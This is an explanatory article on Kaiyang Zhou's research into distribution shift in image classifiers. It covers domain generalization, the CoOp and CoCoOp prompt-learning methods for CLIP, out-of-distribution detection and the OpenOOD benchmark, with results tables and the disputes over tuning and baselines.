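# Kaiyang Zhou's research on distribution shift: its influence, its critics and its bearing on safe deployment

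## Kaiyang Zhou's research and the kinds of distribution shift it studies

Kaiyang Zhou is a computer scientist at Hong Kong Baptist University who studies how image-recognition models behave under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A classifier trained on daytime photographs may later be given night scenes, drawings, or pictures of things it has no label for. Ordinary training gives little assurance in such cases because it assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. With co-authors, Zhou has written surveys of research on this problem, built benchmarks (shared tests for comparing methods) and proposed ways to adapt large pre-trained models.

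According to his web page, Zhou completed a PhD under Tao Xiang at the University of Surrey in the United Kingdom, held a postdoctoral post with Ziwei Liu and Chen Change Loy at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and then became an assistant professor in Hong Kong. His thesis, which he lists under 2020, is titled *Adaptation and Generalization Across Domains in Visual Recognition with Deep Neural Networks*. Two of his conference papers from the same year propose ways of generating artificial images to broaden a training set.

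He is the first author of three later papers. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed a decade of research on preparing models for settings from which no training data exist. *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced CoOp, short for Context Optimization, which adapts CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, by learning prompts from a few labelled images. These prompts did poorly on classes outside their training set, and *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2022) revised the method as CoCoOp to reduce that weakness.

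Jingkang Yang, a colleague at Nanyang, is the first author of the papers on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and Zhou is second author of two of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) brought five overlapping research areas under one set of definitions. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Yang, Zhou and Liu argued that a detector must also tolerate harmless changes in appearance. Zhou's contribution to the benchmark *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) is harder to judge, since he is twelfth of sixteen authors. He is not an author of its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

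### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Suppose a classifier trained on sharp colour photographs labels every image as either a dog or a car. It is then given three images unlike those it was trained on: a blurred photograph of a dog, a pencil sketch of a dog, and a photograph of a bicycle.

In the domain generalization survey, Zhou and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution P(X,Y) over images X and labels Y, which specifies how often each combination of image and label occurs. This distribution equals P(Y|X)P(X), where P(X) describes how often each image occurs and P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given image.

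Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the classes stay the same. Blurred photographs and sketches that were rare or absent in training have become common, but a sketch of a dog still belongs to the class "dog". Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes that the model never learned to recognize, as the bicycle does. Yang and colleagues point out that a shift in P(Y) also shifts P(X), because new kinds of object produce new kinds of image. The bicycle therefore looks unusual too, so you can't tell from an unusual appearance alone which shift has occurred.

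The classifier has a correct label available for both dogs, so the remedy is generalization, which means labeling them correctly despite their appearance. Higher accuracy cannot help with the bicycle, because a standard classifier divides a total probability of one among the labels it has. It will return dog or car, and neural networks often do so with high confidence. The system needs an additional step, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, that scores how unusual the input is and withholds the label once the score crosses a threshold.

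A deployed system faces both demands, and they can conflict. A detector that reacts to any odd appearance will reject the sketched dog along with the bicycle. Yang, Zhou and Liu therefore proposed the full-spectrum setting, in which a detector has to flag the bicycle and accept both dogs. Zhang and colleagues adopted this setting in their benchmark and gave a blurry dog as an example of an image that should keep its label.

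Researchers use "out-of-distribution" in different senses. In domain generalization, they apply it to the sketched dog because sketches come from a new domain. In the full-spectrum paper, Yang and colleagues count the same image as in-distribution because dog is a known class, and they report that earlier detection benchmarks either left such images out or treated them as out-of-distribution. For some tasks, though, designers do want the system to flag covariate shift. In the detection survey, Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification, where a cautious system might answer only for inputs that match its training data exactly, and game-playing programs that nobody expects to work in a different game environment. Whether a system should label the blurred dog or decline to answer therefore depends on the system's purpose as well as on the image.

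### The domain generalization survey

Domain generalization is the attempt to classify the two dogs correctly without training on any blurred or sketched images. In Zhou and colleagues' formal statement of the problem, a developer has labelled data from K source domains, each with a different distribution P⁽ᵏ⁾(X,Y). The model will face a target domain whose distribution differs from all K. Using only the source data, the developer must find a function f from images to labels that minimizes prediction error on the target. Most research assumes K > 1, in the hope that features shared by photographs, paintings and cartoons, such as the outline of a dog's head, will also appear in sketches. With K = 1, there are no other source domains to compare, and the problem is close to the study of robustness to image corruptions.

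The survey traces the formal problem to work by Blanchard and colleagues in 2011 on sorting cells in blood samples. Samples differ from patient to patient, and a laboratory cannot collect data from future patients. In computer vision, Torralba and Efros found that a person classifier's accuracy fell from 99.6% on Caltech101, the dataset it was trained on, to 11.8% on another dataset, LabelMe.

Much of the research assumes that only P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues warn that this assumption is safe only when the image causes the label. When the label causes the image, a shift in P(X) can also change P(Y|X). For example, a disease produces the shadow on an X-ray. If the disease becomes more common, a patient with the same faint shadow is more likely to have it, and a classifier with the old P(Y|X) will underestimate the risk even though the shadows look the same.

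Domain generalization is most closely related to domain adaptation, but the two differ in what the developer knows about the target. In domain adaptation, a developer who expects sketches and can gather some, even without labels, has a sample from the target's P(X) and can adjust the model to it. In domain generalization, the developer has no such sample, either because collecting one is impractical (street scenes in every kind of weather) or because nobody knows yet where the model will run. Test-time training falls between the two because the model adjusts itself to incoming images, one at a time or in small batches. Zhou and colleagues expect it to outperform domain generalization, but to require computing power on the device and add a delay that is too long for some real-time uses.

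Zhou and his coauthors sort domain generalization methods into eight families: aligning the source domains in the model's internal features, meta-learning (rehearsing domain shift during training), data augmentation, ensembles, self-supervised learning, separating domain-specific from shared features, regularization, and techniques for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge a gap in the reasoning behind alignment, since features that stay constant across the source domains may not stay constant in a domain not used in training. Researchers dispute whether these specialized methods beat ordinary training at all.

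Researchers usually test the methods by leaving one domain out. The dataset PACS, for instance, holds 9,991 images in four domains: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A group trains its model on three of them and tests it on the fourth without adjusting it, and can repeat this by holding out each domain in turn. It then reports either the average accuracy over the held-out domains or the accuracy in the worst of them. The average can obscure a poor result in one domain, since accuracies of 95, 90, 85 and 50% would average 80%.

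Before the test, researchers can tune a model on images from the training domains, from a source domain set aside for the purpose, or from the test domain itself. Tuning on the test domain uses data that the definition of the problem rules out, and Zhou and colleagues advise care with it because the results can mislead in either direction. The test also usually keeps the classes constant, so a high score is evidence that a model can recognize familiar classes in a new style, such as dogs in sketches, but not that it can recognize new classes, such as bicycles.

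### How CLIP classifies an image

A conventional classifier has a fixed list of labels, and adding one means collecting images and training again. CLIP does without this step. It consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. Its developers trained the networks on 400 million image-text pairs, so that an image and its own text received vectors pointing in similar directions and mismatched pairs did not. Classification then requires only sentences, as Zhou and colleagues explain in the CoOp paper. The user writes "a photo of a dog." and "a photo of a car.", which the text network turns into vectors w₁ and w₂. The image network turns the picture x into a vector f. The cosine of the angle between f and each sentence vector measures how well they match, and the following formula converts the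 cosines into probabilities for K classes:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(w_i,f)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(w_j,f)/\tau)}$$

CLIP learns a constant, τ, in training that controls how strongly small differences in cosine affect the probabilities. Suppose τ is 0.01 and a sketch of a dog has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog sentence and 0.22 with the car sentence. The odds in favour of "dog" are then e⁶ to 1, or about 400 to 1, so CLIP gives that label a probability of 99.8%. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples from the task. CoOp keeps both networks unchanged and replaces the words around the class name with vectors that it learns from a few labelled images.

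CLIP relaxes the limit that a training set places on the classes, but it can still choose only from the user's list. Adding the bicycle takes one more sentence, though someone has to think of it. If the list contains only dog and car, their probabilities still add up to one. With cosines of 0.20 for dog and 0.24 for car, the formula would give the bicycle a 98% probability of being a car.

### Citations and use of the code

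By 26 July 2026, the citation database Scopus had counted 3,368 citations of *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, by Zhou, Yang and colleagues. In April 2026, Zhou said his work had been cited more than 15,000 times in total, without naming an index. Indexes differ in what they count, so dividing the first number by the second would not give the paper's share of his citations.

The code also has a following on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can star a project or make a copy of it, called a fork. The CoOp code had 1,885 stars and 210 forks on 8 March 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. By September 2026, the listing site Good First Issue showed 2,220 stars and 233 forks, a rise in stars of about 18% in eighteen months. Dassl, Zhou's toolbox for domain adaptation, domain generalization and semi-supervised learning (training on a mixture of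 labelled and unlabelled data), had 1,428 stars and 196 forks. Zhou and colleagues reused CoOp's code to build CoCoOp, and a project on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and software, includes a copy of Dassl.

These numbers measure use and attention, not validity. Later authors may cite a method because they rely on it, need a result to beat, or think it is wrong.

### Safety motives

The argument for OOD detection in these papers is largely about safety. Yang and colleagues write that an autonomous driving system must warn the driver and hand over control when it detects scenes or objects that were absent from its training. They also give a milder example, in which a food classifier should reject a selfie instead of naming a dish. They open the OpenOOD paper by calling detection vital to safety-critical applications.

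In the full-spectrum paper, Yang and colleagues argue that overconfident predictions on unfamiliar images could endanger users, and that humans should judge the images a detector rejects. They also built a medical test in which a model learns to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one image bank in the Valencia region. The model should then accept chest X-rays from other sources, including Hannover Medical School, and reject X-rays of bones.

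This explains why the researchers chose the problem, but their experiments test only part of it. A benchmark of still images can measure how well a score separates known classes from unknown ones. It doesn't measure how early the warning comes or whether the driver is ready to take the wheel, and a safe handover on the road also depends on both.

Zhou's first-author papers focus more on practical deployment. In the survey, Zhou and colleagues describe domain shift as a serious obstacle to using machine learning at scale. They say they developed CoOp because writing good prompts by hand takes time and expertise, and they want to make large models easier and cheaper for others to adapt.

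In 2023, Zhou edited a special issue of the *International Journal of Computer Vision* on "the promises and dangers of large vision models" with Ziwei Liu, Xiaohua Zhai, Chunyuan Li and Kate Saenko. Its call for papers lists risks and difficulties including the cost and environmental impact of training, social bias from unevenly distributed web data, and weak commonsense reasoning. The eleven papers in the issue cover pre-training, transfer to new tasks and robustness, including the handling of out-of-distribution (OOD) examples. Zhou's current project at Hong Kong Baptist University, which runs from 2025 to 2027, has "responsible visual decision-making" in its title.

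The detection survey comes closest to the wider debate about AI risk. In its opening sentence, Yang and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a paper on existential risk. But they claim in that sentence only that visual recognition systems should reject unfamiliar inputs, and the citations are not evidence of what Zhou thinks about larger dangers from AI.

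## Prompt learning for CLIP: the CoOp and CoCoOp baselines and their overfitting

CLIP's accuracy depends on the words around the class name. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, Zhou and colleagues gained more than five points by adding "a" before the name. CoOp learns these words (the context) from data. It became a standard baseline, and much later work tries to improve its accuracy on classes it was not trained on.

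### How CoOp learns a prompt

CLIP's text network first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector of 512 numbers. Nothing requires these vectors to match real words. CoOp therefore replaces "a photo of a" with M adjustable vectors and leaves the class name as it is:

$$t_i=[V]_1[V]_2\ldots[V]_M[\mathrm{CLASS}]_i$$

The text network g turns this prompt into a vector g(tᵢ), which takes the place of the sentence vector wᵢ in CLIP's usual formula.

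The developer collects between 1 and 16 labelled images per class and starts the M vectors at random values. For each training image, the formula gives a probability for every class. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is large when that probability is low. The gradient of the loss passes back through the text network to the M vectors, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adjusts only these vectors, in small steps, to reduce the loss. All classes share the same M vectors, so with M = 4 there are only 2,048 numbers to learn.

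Zhou and colleagues also tried a separate context for each class. This worked better on some specialized datasets, such as aircraft models, but usually worse with fewer than eight images per class. There is also no obvious way to extend it to a class without training images.

The learned vectors are hard to interpret. For a dataset of pets, the nearest real words included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full set did not form a sensible phrase. A developer therefore can't tell whether a learned prompt is too narrow by reading it, and has to test it.

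### Results on eleven datasets and four shifted test sets

The main test covered eleven datasets: ImageNet, everyday objects, pets, cars, flowers, food, aircraft, scenes, textures, satellite images and human actions. With 16 images per class, CoOp averaged about 15 points more than hand-written prompts. The gain exceeded 45 points on satellite images (EuroSAT) and 20 on textures (DTD), but was 4.77 points on ImageNet and small on OxfordPets. On Food101, CoOp did worse than the hand-written prompt. Zhou and colleagues attributed the Food101 result to noisy training images, some with wrong labels, and saw signs of overfitting on both Food101 and OxfordPets.

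Zhou and his coauthors then tested robustness to covariate shift by training the prompt on ImageNet and applying it, unchanged, to four variants with the same class names. ImageNetV2 contains newly collected photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. With ViT-B/16, the strongest image network they tried, and 4 context tokens, CoOp beat zero-shot CLIP on all four. Its lead was 5.0 points on ImageNet itself, 3.7 on V2, 2.2 on A, 1.7 on Sketch and 1.2 on R. With the older ResNet-50 network and 16 context tokens, CoOp fell below zero-shot CLIP on Sketch (32.74% against 33.32%) and on R (54.96% against 56.00%). Shorter contexts were generally more robust, and they thought this was probably because shorter contexts overfit less.

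The zero-shot baseline in this test was a single hand-written prompt. CLIP's developers had already shown that averaging over many prompts, such as "a bad photo of the dog", works better. Zhou and colleagues compared CoOp with such an ensemble only on ImageNet, where CoOp won by 71.92% to 68.74%. The comparison on the shifted sets came from Shu, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models*, who used an ensemble of 80 prompts. Their results with ViT-B/16, in per cent, were:

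| Method | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, one prompt | 66.73 | 60.86 | 46.09 | 47.87 | 73.98 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 68.34 | 61.88 | 48.24 | 49.89 | 77.65 |
| CoOp | 71.51 | 64.20 | 47.99 | 49.71 | 75.21 |
| CoCoOp | 71.02 | 64.07 | 48.75 | 50.63 | 76.18 |

The learned prompts still lead the ensemble by more than two points on V2, whose images most resemble ImageNet's. On the other three sets, the ensemble averages 58.6%, CoOp 57.6% and CoCoOp 58.5%. Shu and colleagues concluded that prompts trained on ImageNet have "no advantage" over the ensemble under the larger shifts. CoOp is therefore more robust than a single hand-written prompt, but a user can gain about as much robustness from better wording, without any labelled images.

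Their own method adjusts the prompt separately for each test image. It makes 64 versions of the image, mostly random crops, and keeps the 10% with the most confident predictions. It then takes one training step to make the average of those predictions more confident. This raised average accuracy over the four shifted sets to 60.81%, compared with 59.42% for the ensemble, and to 62.83% when it started from CoOp's prompt. The drawback is that every image requires extra memory and a training step.

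Zhou's group also reported results on DOSCO-2k, a set of seven tasks in which the object's surroundings change instead of the artistic style. With ViT-B/16, CoOp averaged 73.3%, CoCoOp 72.7% and CLIP 67.2%. CoOp and CoCoOp trained on images from each task, so part of their lead over CLIP may come from learning the task and not from greater robustness.

### CoCoOp and the test on new classes

The ImageNet variants change how objects look but keep the classes. To test the classes, Zhou and colleagues designed what became known as the base-to-new protocol. They divided the classes of each of the eleven datasets into two equal halves, trained a prompt on 16 images from each base class, and measured accuracy on the two halves separately. For the new classes, the model received the names but no images. The harmonic mean H combines the base accuracy B and the new accuracy N:

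$$H=\frac{2BN}{B+N}$$

CoOp's harmonic mean is 2 × 82.69 × 63.22 / (82.69 + 63.22) = 71.66. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than an ordinary average, so a method can't make up for a very low score on one half with a high score on the other. With an ordinary average, CoOp would have led CLIP by 72.96 to 71.78.

| Method | Base | New | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
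| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |

CLIP scores almost five points higher on the new classes than on the base classes, so the fair comparison is between CoOp and CLIP on the same half. CoOp gained 13.35 points on the base classes and lost 11.00 on the new ones. On textures, it raised base accuracy from 53.24% to 79.44% and cut new accuracy from 59.90% to 41.18%. Its learned context had become so specific to the training classes that it worked less well than a generic sentence on the others. CLIP's figures are slightly inflated, though, because its developers had tuned the hand-written prompts on test data from all the classes.

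Zhou and colleagues attributed CoOp's overfitting to its fixed context. CoCoOp adds a small network that takes CLIP's vector for the image and produces a vector π, which is added to each of the M context vectors, so the prompt for a sketched dog differs from the prompt for a photographed one. The researchers argued that training would then fit the context more to individual images and less to a particular set of classes. CoCoOp has 34,816 trainable parameters, so they checked whether size alone explained its improvement over CoOp. A CoOp with 60 context vectors, and nearly as many parameters as CoCoOp, did worse on ImageNet's new classes than the small CoOp (65.34% against 67.88%), while CoCoOp reached 70.43%.

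The per-image vector adds a lot of computation. CoOp can compute one text vector per class and use it for every image in a batch, but CoCoOp has to run the text network again for each image and class, which means 1,000 prompts for a single ImageNet picture. Zhou and his colleagues had to train it one image at a time.

CoCoOp recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy that CoOp lost on new classes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that it still trails CLIP on new classes in 7 of the 11 datasets. The largest gap is on aircraft models, where CoCoOp scored 23.71% and CLIP 36.29%. Depending on the dataset, a user who expects many new classes may do better with CLIP's hand-written prompt.

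Scoring the trained and new classes separately also makes the task easier than it would be in use, because the model never has to distinguish a new class from one it was trained on. The CoCoOp paper includes a test in which all the labels are options for every image. CLIP scored 65.22%, CoOp 65.55% and CoCoOp 69.13%, each about seven points below the simple average of its two separate scores. CoOp barely improved on CLIP, while CoCoOp improved on it by nearly four points. The correct label is always among the options, so this test does not cover OOD detection either.

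### Later attempts to reduce the overfitting

Many later methods are designed to keep the learned prompt close to CLIP's original behavior. ProGrad (2023) allows only updates that agree with zero-shot CLIP's predictions (Wang, Sun and colleagues, *MSGCoOp*, 2025). KgCoOp (2023) instead penalizes the distance between the text vectors of the learned prompt and those of the hand-written one. A survey of the field, *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* (2025), lists ProGrad at 82.48% on base classes and 70.75% on new ones (H = 76.16), and KgCoOp at 80.73% and 73.60% (H = 77.00). ProGrad thus keeps nearly all of CoOp's gain on base classes but remains below CLIP on new ones. It also transfers poorly. After training on ImageNet, it averages 62.71% on the ten other datasets, compared with 63.88% for CoOp and 65.12% for zero-shot CLIP.

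Wang and colleagues use several prompts in parallel. A language model writes short descriptions of what each class looks like, and training pulls the prompts towards those descriptions while a penalty keeps the prompts from becoming too similar. This raised H by 1.10 points over KgCoOp. CPL, a 2025 method, has the highest H in the survey, 80.66. It combines adversarial training with hand-written text and also adds learned vectors to the image network. Its accuracy on new classes, 77.11%, is almost three points above CLIP's, so on average the best methods now raise accuracy on base classes without lowering it on new ones.

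*PPOM* (2026) describes a training-free addition to prompt learning methods. The image network cuts a picture into square patches, and PPOM averages out the effect of where the patch grid falls. When applied to trained prompts from CoOp, KgCoOp and two later methods, it raised the average H of all four. Each comparison uses the same trained prompt with and without PPOM, so random variation in training cannot explain the difference.

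Li, Khoee and Yu (2025) address changes in appearance in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*. They group training images by style without domain labels, learn a prompt for each group, and mix the resulting text vectors according to how closely a new image resembles each group. Averaged over four domain generalization datasets, their method scored 78.85%, CoCoOp 78.41%, CoOp 77.92% and zero-shot CLIP 74.05%. Most of the gap between CLIP and the learned prompts comes from one dataset, Terra Incognita, where CLIP scored 33.95% and CoOp 47.52%. On PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, CLIP already scored 96.10%, so there was little room to improve.

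Small differences between these methods deserve caution. The survey gives CoOp 67.99% on new classes and an H of 74.60, whereas the CoCoOp paper gives 63.22% and 71.66. ProGrad's lead over CoOp in H is therefore 1.6 points with the survey's baseline and 4.5 with the CoCoOp paper's. *Modular Prompt Learning Improves Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes large variation between runs in this test and therefore averages six runs instead of the three used for CoCoOp. It reports an improvement on new classes from 74.95% to 75.63%.

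Papers also differ in what information they use during training. In *Mixture of Prompt Learning for Vision Language Models*, Du, Niu and Zhao (2024) train their method, MoCoOp, using the names of the new classes but not their images. This is reasonable if a developer knows the future classes in advance, but it makes the result hard to compare with that of CoOp, which trains only on base classes.

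### Disputes over tuning, baselines and datasets

Researchers must choose settings for a few-shot method, such as the learning rate and the number of training rounds. If they use hundreds of additional labelled images to do so, the test no longer represents a user who has only a few. In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) examined this problem in adapters, which modify CLIP's output vectors instead of its prompt. When they transferred the best settings from one dataset to another, the adapters performed up to 21% worse than a simple linear classifier. They also cited evidence that some adapter papers had tuned settings on the test set.

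The charge applies less directly to CoOp. Zhou and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and set the length of training by the number of images, with an exception for ImageNet. But later methods often add penalties whose strength has to be tuned, and the effect of tuning is large compared with the methods' gains. In *LE-GDA* (2026), which fits a statistical classifier to CLIP's features, choosing settings on each dataset's own validation images raised the average score by 2.27 points compared with using settings carried over from the other ten datasets. By comparison, KgCoOp leads ProGrad by less than one point in H.

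The baselines are also in dispute. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors. In the CoOp paper, it needed more than four images per class to match zero-shot CLIP, but it was trained from scratch and did not use the class names. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues developed CLAP, a linear probe that starts from CLIP's text vectors. CLAP also penalizes each class's weights for moving away from its text vector, with a strength computed from the training images alone. In a comparison without validation data in *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024), CLAP reached 74.57% with 16 images per class, ProGrad 74.28% and PLOT, another prompt method, 73.94%. These margins are too small to show that linear probes are better, but the results show that they can match prompt learning with less computation when the classes are fixed. If a class is added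 later, a learned prompt can take its name, but a linear probe has no weights for it.

The CoOp paper also dismissed fine-tuning (further training of the network's own weights). Fine-tuning the image network on 16 images per class reduced ImageNet accuracy from 58.18% to 18.28%. Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*. They trained all of CLIP's weights with plain SGD, using the same settings on all eleven datasets, and beat CoOp, a strong linear probe and LoRA (which trains small additions to the weights) at every training-set size tested, from 1 to 16 images per class.

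They trace earlier failures to Adam, a training algorithm that divides each update by an estimate of the typical size of the gradients. With only a handful of images, that estimate is too small, so the updates are too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was between 82 and 213 times the size of SGD's. When they shrank it to match, Adam's average accuracy over six datasets rose from 14.51% to 76.03%, slightly above SGD's 74.93%. Adam may not explain the CoOp paper's result, because Zhou and colleagues trained CoOp with SGD and may have used it for the fine-tuning too. Still, the finding weakens the general claim that a few images are too few to train the whole model. It covers only classes with training images, so it does not show which approach is better for new classes.

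Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, also find that elaborate methods often have a negligible advantage over full fine-tuning. They object to the usual practice of averaging results over about three random draws of training images without reporting error bars. In an experiment on satellite images with one image per class, the 95% interval for a single draw ran from below 50% to above 80%. That experiment used an image-only model, DINOv2, so the spread for CLIP prompts may differ.

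They also criticize the eleven datasets because most of the images come from modern cities and resemble parts of ImageNet, several of the tasks are now easy, and the car dataset has many wrong labels. Mrabah and colleagues still tested on them in November 2026. Repeated use gives researchers many chances to keep whatever happens to work on these datasets. *Generalizable Prompt Learning of CLIP* adds that accuracy on base classes has almost stopped rising and that few generalization studies use fewer than 16 images per class.

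Researchers have proposed several remedies for the tuning problem. Luo and colleagues combine predictions from a range of settings instead of selecting one. On one-image satellite tasks, nine individual settings scored between 42% and 71%, and the combination scored 70.72% without any validation images. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) introduces a validation score for deciding when to stop training, which improved four fine-tuning methods. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, studied classifiers that mix CLIP's text vector for a class with the average of its training images. They chose the mixing ratio by leaving out one training image at a time, and came within 0.9 points of the best ratio found on the test set. Even with that best ratio, the classifiers averaged 1.9 points below CLAP.

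## Detecting inputs from unknown classes: the survey, OpenOOD and disputes over its tests

OOD detection is meant for images whose correct label is missing from those the model can choose, and none of these prompt-learning tests includes such an image. Before the 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and two co-authors, researchers had studied this problem under several names, with separate methods and tests.

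### Five related problems

In the survey, Yang and colleagues separate five problems with four either-or questions:

- Should the system flag covariate shift or semantic shift?
- Do the known data contain one class or several?
- Must the system also classify the known inputs, or only flag the unknown ones?
- Does the system learn from a training set before it meets test data, or does it receive all the data at once?

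Anomaly detection compares each input with a single definition of normal. In sensory anomaly detection, the shift is covariate, as when an inspection system flags a scratched part of a familiar kind. In semantic anomaly detection, the input belongs to another class, as when a hot-dog detector receives a picture of a steak. Novelty detection has the same formal definition as semantic anomaly detection, but its users usually want the new classes as material for further learning. A novelty detector for dogs and cars would flag a bicycle without having to tell dogs from cars. Open-set recognition and OOD detection require the system both to flag new classes and to tell the known ones apart. Outlier detection has no separate training set, so the system looks for items that differ from the majority.

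For classifiers, open-set recognition and OOD detection are the same task, but researchers test them differently. For open-set recognition, they split the classes of one dataset, for instance by training on six of the ten digits and using the other four as unknown classes. For OOD detection, they treat all the classes in one dataset as known and take the unknown classes from another dataset. The second dataset may also differ in resolution, background and style, so a detector can succeed by picking up on those differences without recognizing that the class is new.

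Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), writing without Zhou, revised the scheme for models such as CLIP in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. Among papers using such models at leading venues up to June 2024, they found thirteen on OOD detection, six on sensory anomaly detection and none on open-set recognition, whose tests OOD researchers had adopted. They also changed the definition of an unknown input, because CLIP's training data is too broad for "unlike the training data" to describe the task. An image now counts as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed.

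### Scores, thresholds and metrics

Let S(x) be a detector's score for an image x, and λ its threshold. The detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ. The standard baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), uses the probability that the classifier assigns to its top label:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_i p(y=i\mid x)$$

With a threshold of 0.30, MSP flags an image whose top label has a probability of 0.60, because its score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. But a bicycle that the classifier labels a car with a probability of 0.98 scores 0.02 and passes.

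Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a method rates a random unknown image as more likely to be unknown than a random known one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose three known images have top-label probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unknown images have 0.95 and 0.50. MSP ranks four of the six known-unknown pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 67%.

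FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, so its meaning depends on which images count as positive. In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues treat known images as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of unknown images that it also accepts. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat unknown images as positive, so FPR@95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the two FPR@95 figures measure different errors and are not comparable.

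### OpenOOD and its corrections

Yang and colleagues built OpenOOD because some papers reported results only on datasets that suited their methods, and scores on some older tests already exceeded 99%. They put 35 methods into one codebase, 22 from OOD detection and the rest from neighbouring fields. The nine benchmarks follow the survey's taxonomy, with one for anomaly detection, four for open-set recognition and four for OOD detection.

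Each OOD benchmark pairs a known dataset with near-OOD datasets, which differ from it mainly in their classes, and far-OOD datasets, which also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CIFAR-100 is near and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far. The researchers removed images of known classes from the OOD datasets, including 1,207 from one of the near-OOD datasets for CIFAR-10.

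The first version had a more serious flaw. Some detectors train on outliers, which are extra images that stand in for unknown classes. In v1, the outlier classes overlapped with the classes that the test presented as unknown, so a detector could learn the shared classes in training. Zhang and colleagues, seven of whom had worked on v1, reported that this had silently turned detection into a trivial supervised classification problem.

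OpenOOD v1.5 kept the classes for outlier training, tuning and testing strictly separate and trained most models three times instead of once. Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about outliers, still did well on CIFAR-10, with a near-OOD AUROC of 94.82% against 88.03% for MSP. On CIFAR-100, it led MSP by eight points on near-OOD images but by less than four on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues attribute its near-OOD success on CIFAR-100 to a resemblance between the outliers and one of the test sets, which separating the classes did not remove.

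No method did best on every benchmark. The table gives AUROC in per cent for MSP and two other methods that work on an already trained classifier. KNN measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training images, and ASH simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score. ImageNet-1K is the standard 1,000-class ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it.

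| Method | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 83.34 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 81.57 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 82.38 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

ASH is the best of the three on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet-1K results come from a ResNet-50, and ASH did significantly worse when Zhang and colleagues switched to vision transformers. A developer therefore can't choose a detector from the leaderboard without testing it on their own model.

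### Full-spectrum detection and SEM

For the full-spectrum setting, in which a detector must also accept restyled images of known classes, Yang and colleagues proposed a score called SEM, an attempt to subtract the effect of appearance. Let x now stand for the features from the network's last layer, which reflect both class and style. Let xₙ stand for the means and standard deviations of the first layer's outputs, which mostly reflect style. If the class features xₛ are independent of style, then p(x) = p(xₛ)p(xₙ), and

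$$\mathrm{SEM}(x)=\log p(x_s)=\log p(x)-\log p(x_n)$$

The researchers estimate p(x) and p(xₙ) with Gaussian mixture models fitted to the training images. Unlike S(x), SEM is high for known classes. Suppose log p(x) is −12 for a sketched dog and −10 for a photographed bicycle, so the sketch looks more unusual. If log p(xₙ) is −9 for the sketch and −1 for the photograph, SEM is −3 for the dog and −9 for the bicycle, which correctly ranks the dog as more likely to belong to a known class. The independence assumption is strong. If most pictures of boats have blue backgrounds, subtracting style also removes some evidence of the class.

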